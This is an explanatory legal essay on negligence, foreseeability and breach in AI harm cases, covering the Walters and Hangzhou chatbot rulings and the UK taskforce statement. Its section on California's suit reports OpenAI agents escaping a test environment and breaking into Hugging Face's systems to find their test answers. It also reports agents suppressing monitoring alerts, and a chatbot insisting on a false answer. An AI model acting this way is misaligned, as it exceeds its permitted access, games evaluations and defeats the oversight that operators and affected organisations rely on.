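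In *United Novelty v Daniels* (1949), a young man was cleaning a machine with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, causing an explosion that killed him. The Mississippi court held his employer liable because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline near a flame. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), Sunayana Rane uses this case to argue that developers cannot escape liability just because nobody predicted how a model would behave.

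In the hospital case, everyone should have expected that a sepsis alarm could lead to late treatment. Whatever went on inside the alarm is like the rat, an unexpected route to that harm. Opacity mostly hides the route, so it rarely makes this kind of harm unforeseeable. If the alarm had instead emailed the patient's records to a stranger, the company's knowledge of its miss rate would not make that foreseeable.

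Courts still have some freedom to decide what counts as a kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slid into a bath of molten liquid at a factory. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover reacted with the liquid a minute or two later and the bath erupted, burning a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim, although it could have described the harm more broadly as burns from hot liquid. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), two teenagers jacked up an abandoned boat to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that children might fall through the rotten planks. The House of Lords held it was enough that the council could have foreseen children meddling with the boat and getting hurt.

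*Acting with AI* argues that when neither the developer nor the user can foresee the specific way an AI system causes harm, a finding of foreseeability becomes a fiction that courts apply after the event. *Doughty* and *Jolley* give that argument some support, because they show that courts can choose how broadly to describe the harm that had to be foreseeable. But courts had this freedom long before AI, and *Jolley* suggests that English courts will now usually choose a fairly broad description when someone suffers physical injury.

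What the defendant knew can matter more than the description. Owners of other ships that burned in the *Wagon Mound* fire brought their own case, and in 1966 the Privy Council ruled for them. An earlier case had found the fire unforeseeable, but the evidence in this one showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and that stopping the leak would have cost nothing. An AI developer's internal test results could make a similar difference.

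Courts also have to judge a party by what people knew at the time. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients who were paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. Nobody in the profession knew of that danger then, so the claims failed. Lord Denning warned, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The same reasoning would apply to the Epic Sepsis Model. A hospital that relied on Epic's own accuracy figures in 2019 has a better excuse than one that did so in 2022, after the University of Michigan published much worse results.

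### Duty, breach and proximate cause

American courts consider foreseeability at up to three stages of a negligence claim:

| Stage | What the defendant must have been able to foresee | Who usually decides | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Some risk of harm to people like the claimant, though states differ | Judge | Patients may depend on the alarm |
| Breach | How likely and how serious an injury was | Jury | The alarm might miss more patients in maternity |
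| Proximate cause | Harm of the same general kind as the harm that occurred | Jury | Late treatment can damage the kidneys |

English courts call the last stage remoteness, and a judge normally decides all three.

Two New York decisions shaped how courts decide who is owed a duty. In *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), the court held that a carmaker owed a duty to people it could expect a defective car to injure, even if they had bought it from a dealer. That reasoning favours a patient who has no contract with the company that built the alarm. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), a guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because it could not have foreseen harm to her. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a duty to everyone else, and that foreseeability should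 matter only when a court decides how far liability extends.

American states still disagree about whether courts should consider foreseeability when deciding if a defendant owed a duty of care. Abungu cites a survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, which found that most state courts consider foreseeability at the duty stage and that most of those look at the particular claimant's injury or risk. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, and courts in Kentucky and New Mexico later did the same. The difference matters because a judge can dismiss a claim for lack of duty before the claimant has seen any of the developer's test results.

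The exact injury matters less at the breach stage. Abungu repeats Cardi's example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because each exposed people to the same dangers. By the same reasoning, a hospital that extends an untested alarm to maternity is just as careless even if no patient develops sepsis that year, although nobody would then have a claim.

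A July 2026 study of 559 US federal court opinions, described in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, found that courts had so far relied mainly on existing law in cases where AI featured in the arguments. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks they can continue to do so with some refinements. He compares the difficulty of proving what an AI caused to that in medical malpractice cases, where courts already deal with uncertain effects of treatment.

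### What users can foresee

The doctor in the hospital could foresee that the alarm would miss some patients, but not that it would miss this one. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) argues that this gives negligence law very little basis for finding fault. Selbst distinguishes AI that copies a human ability, such as recognising a bus, from AI that tries to exceed human ability, such as finding patterns in medical data that doctors miss. A person can check whether there is a bus, but a doctor contradicted by a diagnostic system has no principled way to decide which of them is right, and often learns of the error only from the patient's injury.

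A doctor who cannot detect an AI system's errors could not avoid them by taking more care. So if it was reasonable to use the system at all, a court has to hold the doctor liable either for every undetectable error, which amounts to strict liability, or for none. Selbst expects courts to prefer no liability, which would leave injured people uncompensated.

Selbst accepts that existing doctrine would probably treat these errors as foreseeable. Misdiagnosis is the expected kind of harm from a diagnostic system, patients are the expected victims, and courts do not require anyone to foresee exactly how the harm would occur. But Selbst argues that, in practice, a person who cannot tell a wrong output from a right one cannot prevent the harm.

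That is convincing for the doctor on duty, but much less so for the hospital. Its managers chose where to use the alarm, what threshold to set and what nurses should do when it did not sound, and they could have made each choice more carefully. Selbst argues that the decision to adopt a system comes too early to help a claimant, because once a court accepts that decision as reasonable, it cannot blame anyone for missing an undetectable error. But in the hospital case, the dispute is about the decision to extend the alarm to maternity.

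The argument also fails where users can easily check the output. Several lawyers have submitted court filings that cited cases invented by AI. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that such fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, so a lawyer who signs the filing cannot claim that it was unforeseeable. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, whereas the doctor had no comparable way to check whether the alarm was right to stay silent.

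A person who uses an AI agent can foresee only some of what it will do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write the text and send it, and so might be responsible if the email is defamatory. But an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and the user may foresee very few of them. The paper predicts that users will face more liability as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

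Experiments support Selbst's view that people find it hard to predict which outputs will be wrong. The main ones date from 2023 and 2024, however, and developers have since replaced the models they used. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) told participants whether a person or a language model had answered one question correctly, then asked whether they expected a correct answer to a related question. Across about 19,000 judgements covering 79 tasks, participants were much worse at predicting a model's performance than a person's. The researchers then used these judgements to simulate which questions people would entrust to each model. Where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because their correct answers led people to trust them on questions they got wrong.

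For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave about half of 758 management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received some training in how to use it. The training evidently did not teach the consultants when to distrust GPT-4.

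*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models' errors with people's ratings of how hard each task was. The models did worse on harder tasks but also failed some easy ones, so users could not avoid errors by keeping to easy tasks. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

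These experiments used general-purpose chatbots and participants who had little time to become familiar with them. A nurse who works with one alarm for years may learn its weaknesses. Selbst cites a study of a sepsis system at Duke University's hospitals, where staff developed new intuitions about the AI over time. But much of that experience may stop being useful when the developer updates the model or the hospital moves it to another ward.

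Once this research was published, developers could foresee that users would trust fluent wrong answers. A general warning that errors happen helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), but such a warning does not help users recognise a wrong answer.

### What developers can foresee

If users cannot predict errors, courts may look to whoever built the system. In an article on personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents under US law, Abungu argues that developers should not be able to use opacity as an excuse, because it results from their own choices. Developers favour accuracy and efficiency over models that people can interpret, and choose to let agents act without close supervision.

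Abungu proposes that judges at the duty stage treat it as foreseeable that such agents may injure people through misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended), malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the facts in detail when deciding breach and proximate cause. Claimants would therefore reach a jury more easily, but would still have to show that the developer had been careless.

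However, developers may have had no interpretable alternative. Abungu acknowledges that researchers are still far from explaining how large models work. If every model that can do a task is opaque, the developer's only choice is whether to build one. Choosing opacity can also save lives. If an interpretable alarm misses 20 of 200 patients and an opaque one misses 10, choosing the opaque one prevents ten missed diagnoses. These objections do not defeat the proposal, because a developer can owe a duty without breaching it. But they suggest a better reason for the duty, that the developer usually has the most information about the system and the best means of obtaining more.

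Rane (2026) takes a similar position in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. Rane holds that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, partly because they expect a system that sounds human to behave like one. Developers could foresee much more of this behaviour if they spent the time and money, but they have the least incentive to do so. Responsibility should therefore depend on what each party did with its knowledge of the system's tendencies.

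Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that it should not be used where its decisions could well harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough analyses of the model's behaviour, having independent testers try it on a representative sample of real uses, and releasing data and code that others can check. An approved model would also need a review before anyone put it to a different use. In the hospital case, such a review could have revealed that the company had never tested the alarm on maternity patients.

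Developers may not be able to foresee so much. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that courts can usually allocate responsibility if either the user controls the output or the developer can foresee the harm, but that agents which adapt as they work may weaken both the user's control and the developer's foresight. In earlier cases, OpenAI could not fully explain GPT-4o's flattery, and Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts of eleven models' worst responses were all too low.

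However, a developer doesn't need to predict individual outputs to foresee what kind of harm will occur and roughly how often. The company could have run its alarm on a few hundred maternity records and counted the misses without knowing how the model worked. Rane's claim is therefore strong for errors that ordinary testing would reveal and weaker for rare actions by agents. The presumption against using AI in dangerous areas also seems too broad. It would require a justification for using a sepsis alarm that misses fewer patients than nurses do, but not for relying on the nurses.

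*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, would instead base liability on the reason for the failure. It would also require developers to prioritise workflow provenance, meaning a record of where each part of the system and its data came from. In the hospital example, the company might be liable if the alarm missed the patient because its training data included no pregnant women, and the hospital might be liable if someone there had set the threshold too high.

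The proposal usefully directs attention to something a party did, but investigators often cannot find the reason for a failure. In the hospital replays, the three silent runs might have differed from the rest only in the random choice of text. Courts would need a rule for failures that nobody can explain. Developers would benefit from building systems that are hard to explain if the claimant lost such cases, but a rule that the developer always lost them would come close to strict liability. A reasonable compromise would be to presume against the developer only when the explanation is missing because the developer failed to keep records it should have kept.

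### The incentive not to test

What a company learns from testing its system can later make it liable. Suppose the alarm company tests its system on maternity patients and finds that the system misses 30% of those with sepsis. The company can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable, and the test report becomes the claimant's best evidence. If the company never runs the test, it can truthfully say that it did not know.

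Some invented figures show how strong this incentive can be. The test costs £100,000, and there is a 40% chance that the alarm has a serious problem in maternity. Such a problem would cause £2 million of harm unless the company spent £1 million to fix it. If the company has not tested, the injured patients have only a 30% chance of winning, because a court may accept that the company could not have foreseen the problem.

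| | The company's expected cost | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 40% × 30% × £2m = £240,000 | 40% × £2m = £800,000 |
| Test, and fix any problem | £100,000 + 40% × £1m = £500,000 | £500,000 |

Testing would save society £300,000 on average, but would cost the company £260,000 more than staying ignorant.

Negligence law addresses this by holding parties responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew. If courts held that the company should have tested the alarm, and patients' chance of winning rose from 30% to 90%, not testing would cost the company £720,000 on average, which is more than testing would cost. With these figures, testing is cheaper once patients' chance of winning exceeds 62.5%.

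*Operational Agency* (2026) applies this idea to the AI system's own records. A drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable if its own clinical data predicted it, and the paper argues that a developer likewise cannot claim ignorance of a risk recorded in its system's logs. This argument is persuasive when a log contains an explicit warning, but less so when the paper extends it to the knowledge in a model's training data, since a developer who trains a model on medical textbooks does not thereby learn of every danger described in them. A rule that relied only on logs would also give developers a reason to keep fewer of them.

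The "should have known" standard also has a practical weakness. A claimant who says the company should have run a test usually has to prove what the test would have shown. That is feasible for maternity patients, because an expert can still run the alarm on old records. It is much harder for a danger nobody thought to look for, or for a model the developer has deleted.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) finds such effects especially disturbing because society relies heavily on the developers of the most advanced models to discover and understand the risks. Ramakrishnan calls liability "actively perverse" in certain respects and argues for regulation that would empower government bodies or neutral experts to investigate, evaluate and reduce the risks before harm occurs. Developers would then be less able to avoid learning about risks by not looking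 for them.

Ramakrishnan would still keep liability, and also proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Another proposal is to bring into negligence the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a claimant infer a defect from the way a product failed without identifying the defect. Regulation and liability would each fill some of the other's gaps. A regulator can order a test that no company would choose to run, but it has to think of the test first, while a claimant can sue over a danger that the regulator overlooked.

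### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform in July during cybersecurity evaluations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. It also reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI acknowledges the break-in, but no court has yet tested the state's claims about what the company knew beforehand.

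The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after deliberately omitting or removing the safeguards it includes in its public products. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

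The state also relies on earlier incidents and on OpenAI's own statements. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents over 80 times during tests, although it had made only 27 of those incidents public. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state accuses the company in its complaint of continuing the tests even though it had warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years.

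A general warning that AI could make cyberattacks worse is weak evidence because it predicts no particular failure and applies to every company in the field. Signs that OpenAI's own agents had recently left the same test environment would be far more specific. If courts applied the reasoning in *Hughes*, the state could establish foreseeability by showing that OpenAI could have foreseen that agents with hacking skills might get out and break into someone's systems. It would not have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face in particular.

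Only incidents from before the break-in can show what OpenAI could have foreseen in July, so the total of 80 means little without the date of each incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts. The disclosure may help to justify an order about future conduct, but it is evidence of what OpenAI could foresee in July only if the company already knew about the problem then.

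The case also shows how far AI has moved since Selbst wrote about single-purpose tools in 2020. Selbst used the example of AlphaGo, a program that defeated a champion at the board game Go with a move no human expert expected. The move was unpredictable, but it was still a move in Go. Calling in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been a different kind of surprise. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that OpenAI's agents broke in to find the answers to their test, which is much closer to the bomb threat. Selbst also noted the paradox that once people know a system might do anything, more of what it does may count as foreseeable.

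OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone reports that the company also cited stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published. The first point may hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, since it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable if every major laboratory has identified it. But this again depends on the dates. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its own models' break-ins only after the attack on Hugging Face. The point works better as an argument that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, or that suing only OpenAI is unfair.

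The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits and, as Xinhua reports, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Because the state is not bringing an ordinary negligence claim, a ruling would not settle how a court should treat foreseeability if an injured person sued a developer for negligence.

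If the court counts known incidents against OpenAI without also treating poor monitoring as a failing, other laboratories will have a reason to monitor their agents less. A company that had watched its agents less closely would have had fewer than 80 incidents to acknowledge. The state does allege poor monitoring, pointing out that OpenAI, by its own account, did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

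## Deciding whether anyone failed to take reasonable care

A party can foresee an error and still have taken reasonable care. Every sepsis alarm misses some patients, and a hospital isn't careless merely because it uses one. To prove carelessness, a claimant normally has to identify something the company, the hospital or the doctor should have done differently.

### Weighing a precaution against the harm

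The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, and proposed that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution would prevent only part of the expected harm, its cost has to be compared with that part.

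In AI cases, P usually depends on an error rate that nobody knows exactly. Suppose a company plans to use an AI system for 100,000 decisions, and each error will cost a customer $5,000. The error rate is either 0.1% or 2%, and the company has no reason to think either more likely. Having staff review every decision would cost the company $2 million and catch 80% of the errors.

| | Error rate 0.1% | Error rate 2% | Average |
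|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 100 | 2,000 | 1,050 |
| Loss without review | $0.5m | $10m | $5.25m |
| Loss that review prevents | $0.4m | $8m | $4.2m |
| Cost of review | $2m | $2m | $2m |

Review would waste money if the rate is 0.1%, but the company has to decide before it knows the rate. On average, review prevents $4.2 million of harm and costs $2 million, so Hand's test requires it. Review can be required even when the system is probably safe. If the company had good reason to be 75% confident in the lower rate, review would still prevent $2.3 million of harm on average, which is more than it costs. The company would have to be about 79% confident in the lower rate before it could reasonably skip review.

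The company could also test the system to find out its error rate. In 500 typical cases, it would expect at most one or two errors at the lower rate and about ten at the 2% rate. At $100 per case, the trial would cost $50,000 and leave little doubt about which rate was right. The company could then pay for review only if the rate was 2%.

| What the company does | Average cost of precautions | Average loss to customers | Total |
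|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trial nor review | $0 | $5.25m | $5.25m |
| Review everything | $2m | $1.05m | $3.05m |
| Trial, then review only at 2% | $1.05m | $1.25m | $2.3m |

Reviewing everything has an average net benefit of $2.2 million. A company that knew the rate would gain $6 million from review half the time and skip review the other half, for an average of $3 million. Knowing the rate is therefore worth up to $0.8 million, sixteen times the price of the trial. Deploying the system without a trial or review fails Hand's test. Reviewing everything without a trial is wasteful, but it isn't careless towards customers, who lose slightly less than they would with a trial.

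A court has to use the odds as they stood before the error, which is hard to do once the error has happened. A wrong decision is 20 times as likely at an error rate of 2% as at 0.1%, so seeing one raises the apparent chance that the rate was 2% from 50% to about 95%. By the same standard, a company that skipped both precautions took an unreasonable gamble even if it later learned that its rate was 0.1%.

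Herbosch points out that deployers keep deciding to rely on a system for as long as they use it. In the first 1,000 decisions, the company should expect about one error at the lower rate and 20 at the higher. If customers report the errors, the company will soon know which rate applies and can no longer use uncertainty as an excuse for omitting review. But at the higher rate, finding out this way costs customers $100,000, twice the price of the trial.

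### Objections to the test

Some judges have said that the expense of a precaution cannot excuse a serious risk. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground injured a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords found no negligence because the risk was small. But Lord Reid thought it wrong to consider how difficult precautions would have been. In his view, a club that could not play there without a substantial risk to others should not play there at all.

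English courts do consider cost, as in the second *Wagon Mound* case, where stopping the leak would have cost nothing. But Lord Reid's objection is still strong when one group saves the money and another gets hurt. In the example, the company keeps the $2 million and its customers suffer the errors, yet Hand's formula counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. The formula also requires putting a dollar value on harms such as a lost kidney, and an average loss may not show that one small group suffers most of the errors.

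The figures may also be little better than guesses. If the company had assumed a 10% chance of the higher rate instead of 50%, it would have concluded that review was not worth buying. The calculation is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Here the parties need only argue whether the chance of the higher rate was above 21%.

Herbosch, who applies Hand's formula to AI, acknowledges that negligence law does little to limit how much of a risky activity people undertake. Even after review, errors cost customers $1.05 million on average, and negligence law leaves that loss with them. If the company doubles the number of decisions, it doubles the loss without becoming careless. Strict liability would make the company bear that loss.

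An article in Noema objects that, in practice, AI developers are liable only if a claimant can prove that a well-established precaution they omitted would have prevented the harm. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were likely to fail. Hand's formula isn't limited to well-established precautions, but the cost and effect of a precaution are much easier to prove when other companies already take it.

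### *Walters v. OpenAI*

A claimant who proves only that a developer knew its system made errors has established part of the probability of harm (P) and nothing about the burden of precautions (B). That was one reason Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone.

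Walters hosts nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, and ChatGPT wrongly reported that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI, although according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl already knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen its warnings, and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

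Judge Tracie Cason rejected the claim without a trial, for three separate reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it, given what he knew and how many warnings he had received from ChatGPT.

Second, Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not contest this. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, a much harder standard. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that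 this required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they were probably false.

Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction.

The judge was right that knowing about errors is not enough to establish negligence, since the same argument would make every hospital negligent. Her reliance on industry practice is more debatable. As Goldman notes, OpenAI is so large that it largely sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it. Hand dealt with that problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios, but the court still found the tugs' owner at fault, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.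 A better-prepared claimant could have tried to show that some affordable check would have stopped ChatGPT from inventing accusations against named people.

Suppose instead that ChatGPT had given a doctor the wrong dose and a patient had been injured. The patient would have a real loss and would not have to prove actual malice, which is a rule about speech. A warning to the doctor would not have reached the patient, though OpenAI could argue that the warning made the doctor responsible for checking the dose. The patient would still need evidence that OpenAI had failed to take a reasonable precaution.

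The plaintiffs in *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case still under way in July 2026, allege that ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide and that OpenAI should have built in protection for vulnerable people (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). OpenAI answers that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Under Hand's test, those messages count as a precaution only to the extent that OpenAI could expect them to work, and a company that could see a user ignoring them would have reason to try something else.

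### The Hangzhou ruling and China's national guidance

A Chinese court reached a similar result in December 2025, but explained a developer's duty of care in more detail. On 29 June 2025, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When he corrected it, the chatbot replied that its answer was right and offered him 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it replied that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

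The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used it to make such an offer. It then had to choose between fault liability and the strict liability that applies to defective products. The *People's Court Daily* reports four reasons for choosing fault:

- A general-purpose chatbot has no specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
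- The content it generates is not usually highly dangerous in itself.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control that content.
- Strict liability might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The first reason holds for a single answer but is less convincing for a whole system. Nobody can inspect each answer in advance, but testers can measure how often a system's answers are wrong, as Artificial Analysis does. Similarly, manufacturers inspect samples when they cannot test every item.

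The court described three duties. A provider must strictly prevent content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and add an immediate warning when a question involves major interests. It must also use the industry's usual technical measures to improve accuracy, although it need not guarantee that every answer is right. The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and beside the conversation, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents before answering. The court therefore found no fault. Liang had also produced no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply. The court concluded that the error had not materially affected his decision, and neither side appealed.

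The court's reasoning would have been different if Liang had been injured. He claimed only economic loss, which the law protects against less strongly than bodily injury, so the court could not treat the company's conduct as unlawful merely because he had suffered a loss. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) adds that the court expected more of services in fields such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship, where matching the industry average would not be enough. In those fields, a notice on the welcome page might be inadequate. CTILS leaves open which safeguards such cases would require. Under the fault rule, an injured user would still have to prove that the provider had failed to take reasonable care and that the answer had influenced what happened.

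On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued opinions on AI disputes that made fault the general rule for liability. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the 24 provisions are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, but carry considerable authority with lower courts. Claimants must normally prove fault unless an existing law presumes it or imposes liability without it. The court's reason, much like Hangzhou's, was that heavy liability might discourage innovation while the technology is young.

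Courts judging fault should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it poses, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control the risk. A provider might argue that it could not foresee an error because its system was opaque, while a claimant might argue that an opaque system needed stronger safeguards. The claimant has the better argument when the provider knew before release that the system was opaque and could have added a review step or restricted what the system did.

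Under the opinions, a provider may also be liable for the resulting harm if it learns from a proper complaint that its chatbot is generating content that violates someone's personality rights and does not act promptly. Such a rule would have given Walters a reason to complain to OpenAI before suing. Developers can still be held liable under a fault rule. Zhao mentions that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and held it liable for harm to a young user.

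### The UK statement on duty and breach

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement, by Lavy and colleagues, discusses who owes a duty of care and how a court would decide whether they had breached it. In its main example, a radiologist owes a patient the same duty with or without AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the developer of a tool for reading scans may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make errors, and that those errors were likely to be hard for radiologists to detect and to cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee or that others had not tested properly.

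The taskforce suggests that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. This seems to punish developers for making their products safer. A&O Shearman thinks the effect will be small, because a developer that withheld an update would be more likely to face a claim and, if it did owe a duty, might be in breach for withholding it.

Mandagere writes that a court deciding whether there was a breach would examine which AI system the defendant used, how it was tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to choose it, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Industry guidance and expert evidence would help. Nobody writes the rules of a system that learns from data, so the court would instead look at the training data and how the outputs were tested. A claim might fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it hard to predict how the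 system would go wrong.

That last point could excuse a great deal, but the taskforce also thinks it "highly likely" that developers or deployers would be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes this passage and concludes that greater autonomy makes liability more likely. Liability can still be likely if the excuse is narrow. A programmer may be unable to predict how an agent will get around a restriction, but can foresee that it might do so and can reduce the damage by limiting its access or requiring approval for dangerous steps.

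Professionals are held to their own standard of care. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects these cases to remain central. A doctor who does not understand an AI tool well enough, or fails to supervise its output, may be found negligent. But if the doctor reasonably relied on the tool and its output was wrong, the claim against the doctor fails, and the patient has to consider whether the developer was at fault.

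Professionals may find it hard to check a system. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the taskforce recognised this in its January 2026 draft and expected courts to find in some cases that professionals could not reasonably have checked any further, and in others that they should not have used AI at all. The *Bolam* test offers little help in choosing between these findings when a tool is so new that doctors have no common practice. A written record can help, and Clyde & Co advises clinicians who use chatbots to note why they used the tool, what they asked and why they agreed with the answer. If a professional should have recorded a decision about an output's reliability and did not, a court may view the claimant's evidence more generously.

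### Choosing a comparator

Whether a sepsis alarm with a 10% miss rate is acceptable depends on what a court compares it with. Suppose nurses alone miss 12% of sepsis patients, a rival alarm misses 6%, and the company advertises a miss rate of 5%. The alarm then performs better than nurses alone but worse than its rival, and it misses twice as many patients as the company advertised.

Developers often aim for their AI to outperform people. Herbosch warns that this can be hard to prove, because hospitals may never have recorded how often their staff were wrong, and that matching people may no longer be enough as AI improves. Comparing the AI with people can also leave out the best option, which is to use both. If nurses kept making their own checks, and their misses were unrelated to the alarm's, together they would miss only 1.2% of patients (12% × 10%). The real figure would be higher, because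 unusual cases can mislead both. Even so, a hospital that replaced the checks with the alarm could claim to have reduced misses from 12% to 10% while giving up a much larger improvement.

Herbosch also argues that a developer isn't negligent merely because a competitor's system is more accurate, since a less accurate one may be cheaper or available to more people. A deployer can use Hand's formula to help choose between systems. If the hospital treats 200 sepsis patients a year, the rival system would prevent eight misses. If one miss in ten causes permanent kidney damage, it would prevent 0.8 injuries a year. If the rival cost £200,000 a year more, the hospital would have to buy it only if the hospital valued preventing each injury at more than £250,000.

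The company's published figure matters most in contract. If the company guaranteed the hospital a miss rate of no more than 5%, a higher rate broke the contract however careful the company was, a point HSF Kramer notes in the taskforce's draft. In negligence, a published figure matters because people rely on it. A hospital that expects 5% may reasonably employ fewer nurses to make extra checks than one that expects 10%. If the company's tests had shown 10%, publishing 5% was at least careless. If its tests had honestly shown 5%, the gap may have come from distribution shift, and the question is whether anyone should have noticed.

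### Carelessness in not using AI

As AI improves, a professional may be careless for not using it. The taskforce suggests that a patient might have a claim against a radiologist who did not use a system that was effective at finding tumours, particularly if the decision not to use it did not withstand logical analysis. It gives a similar example of a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider using AI to review a very large number of documents. A&O Shearman asks why professionals should not be left to choose their own tools, and infers that liability is likely only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome.

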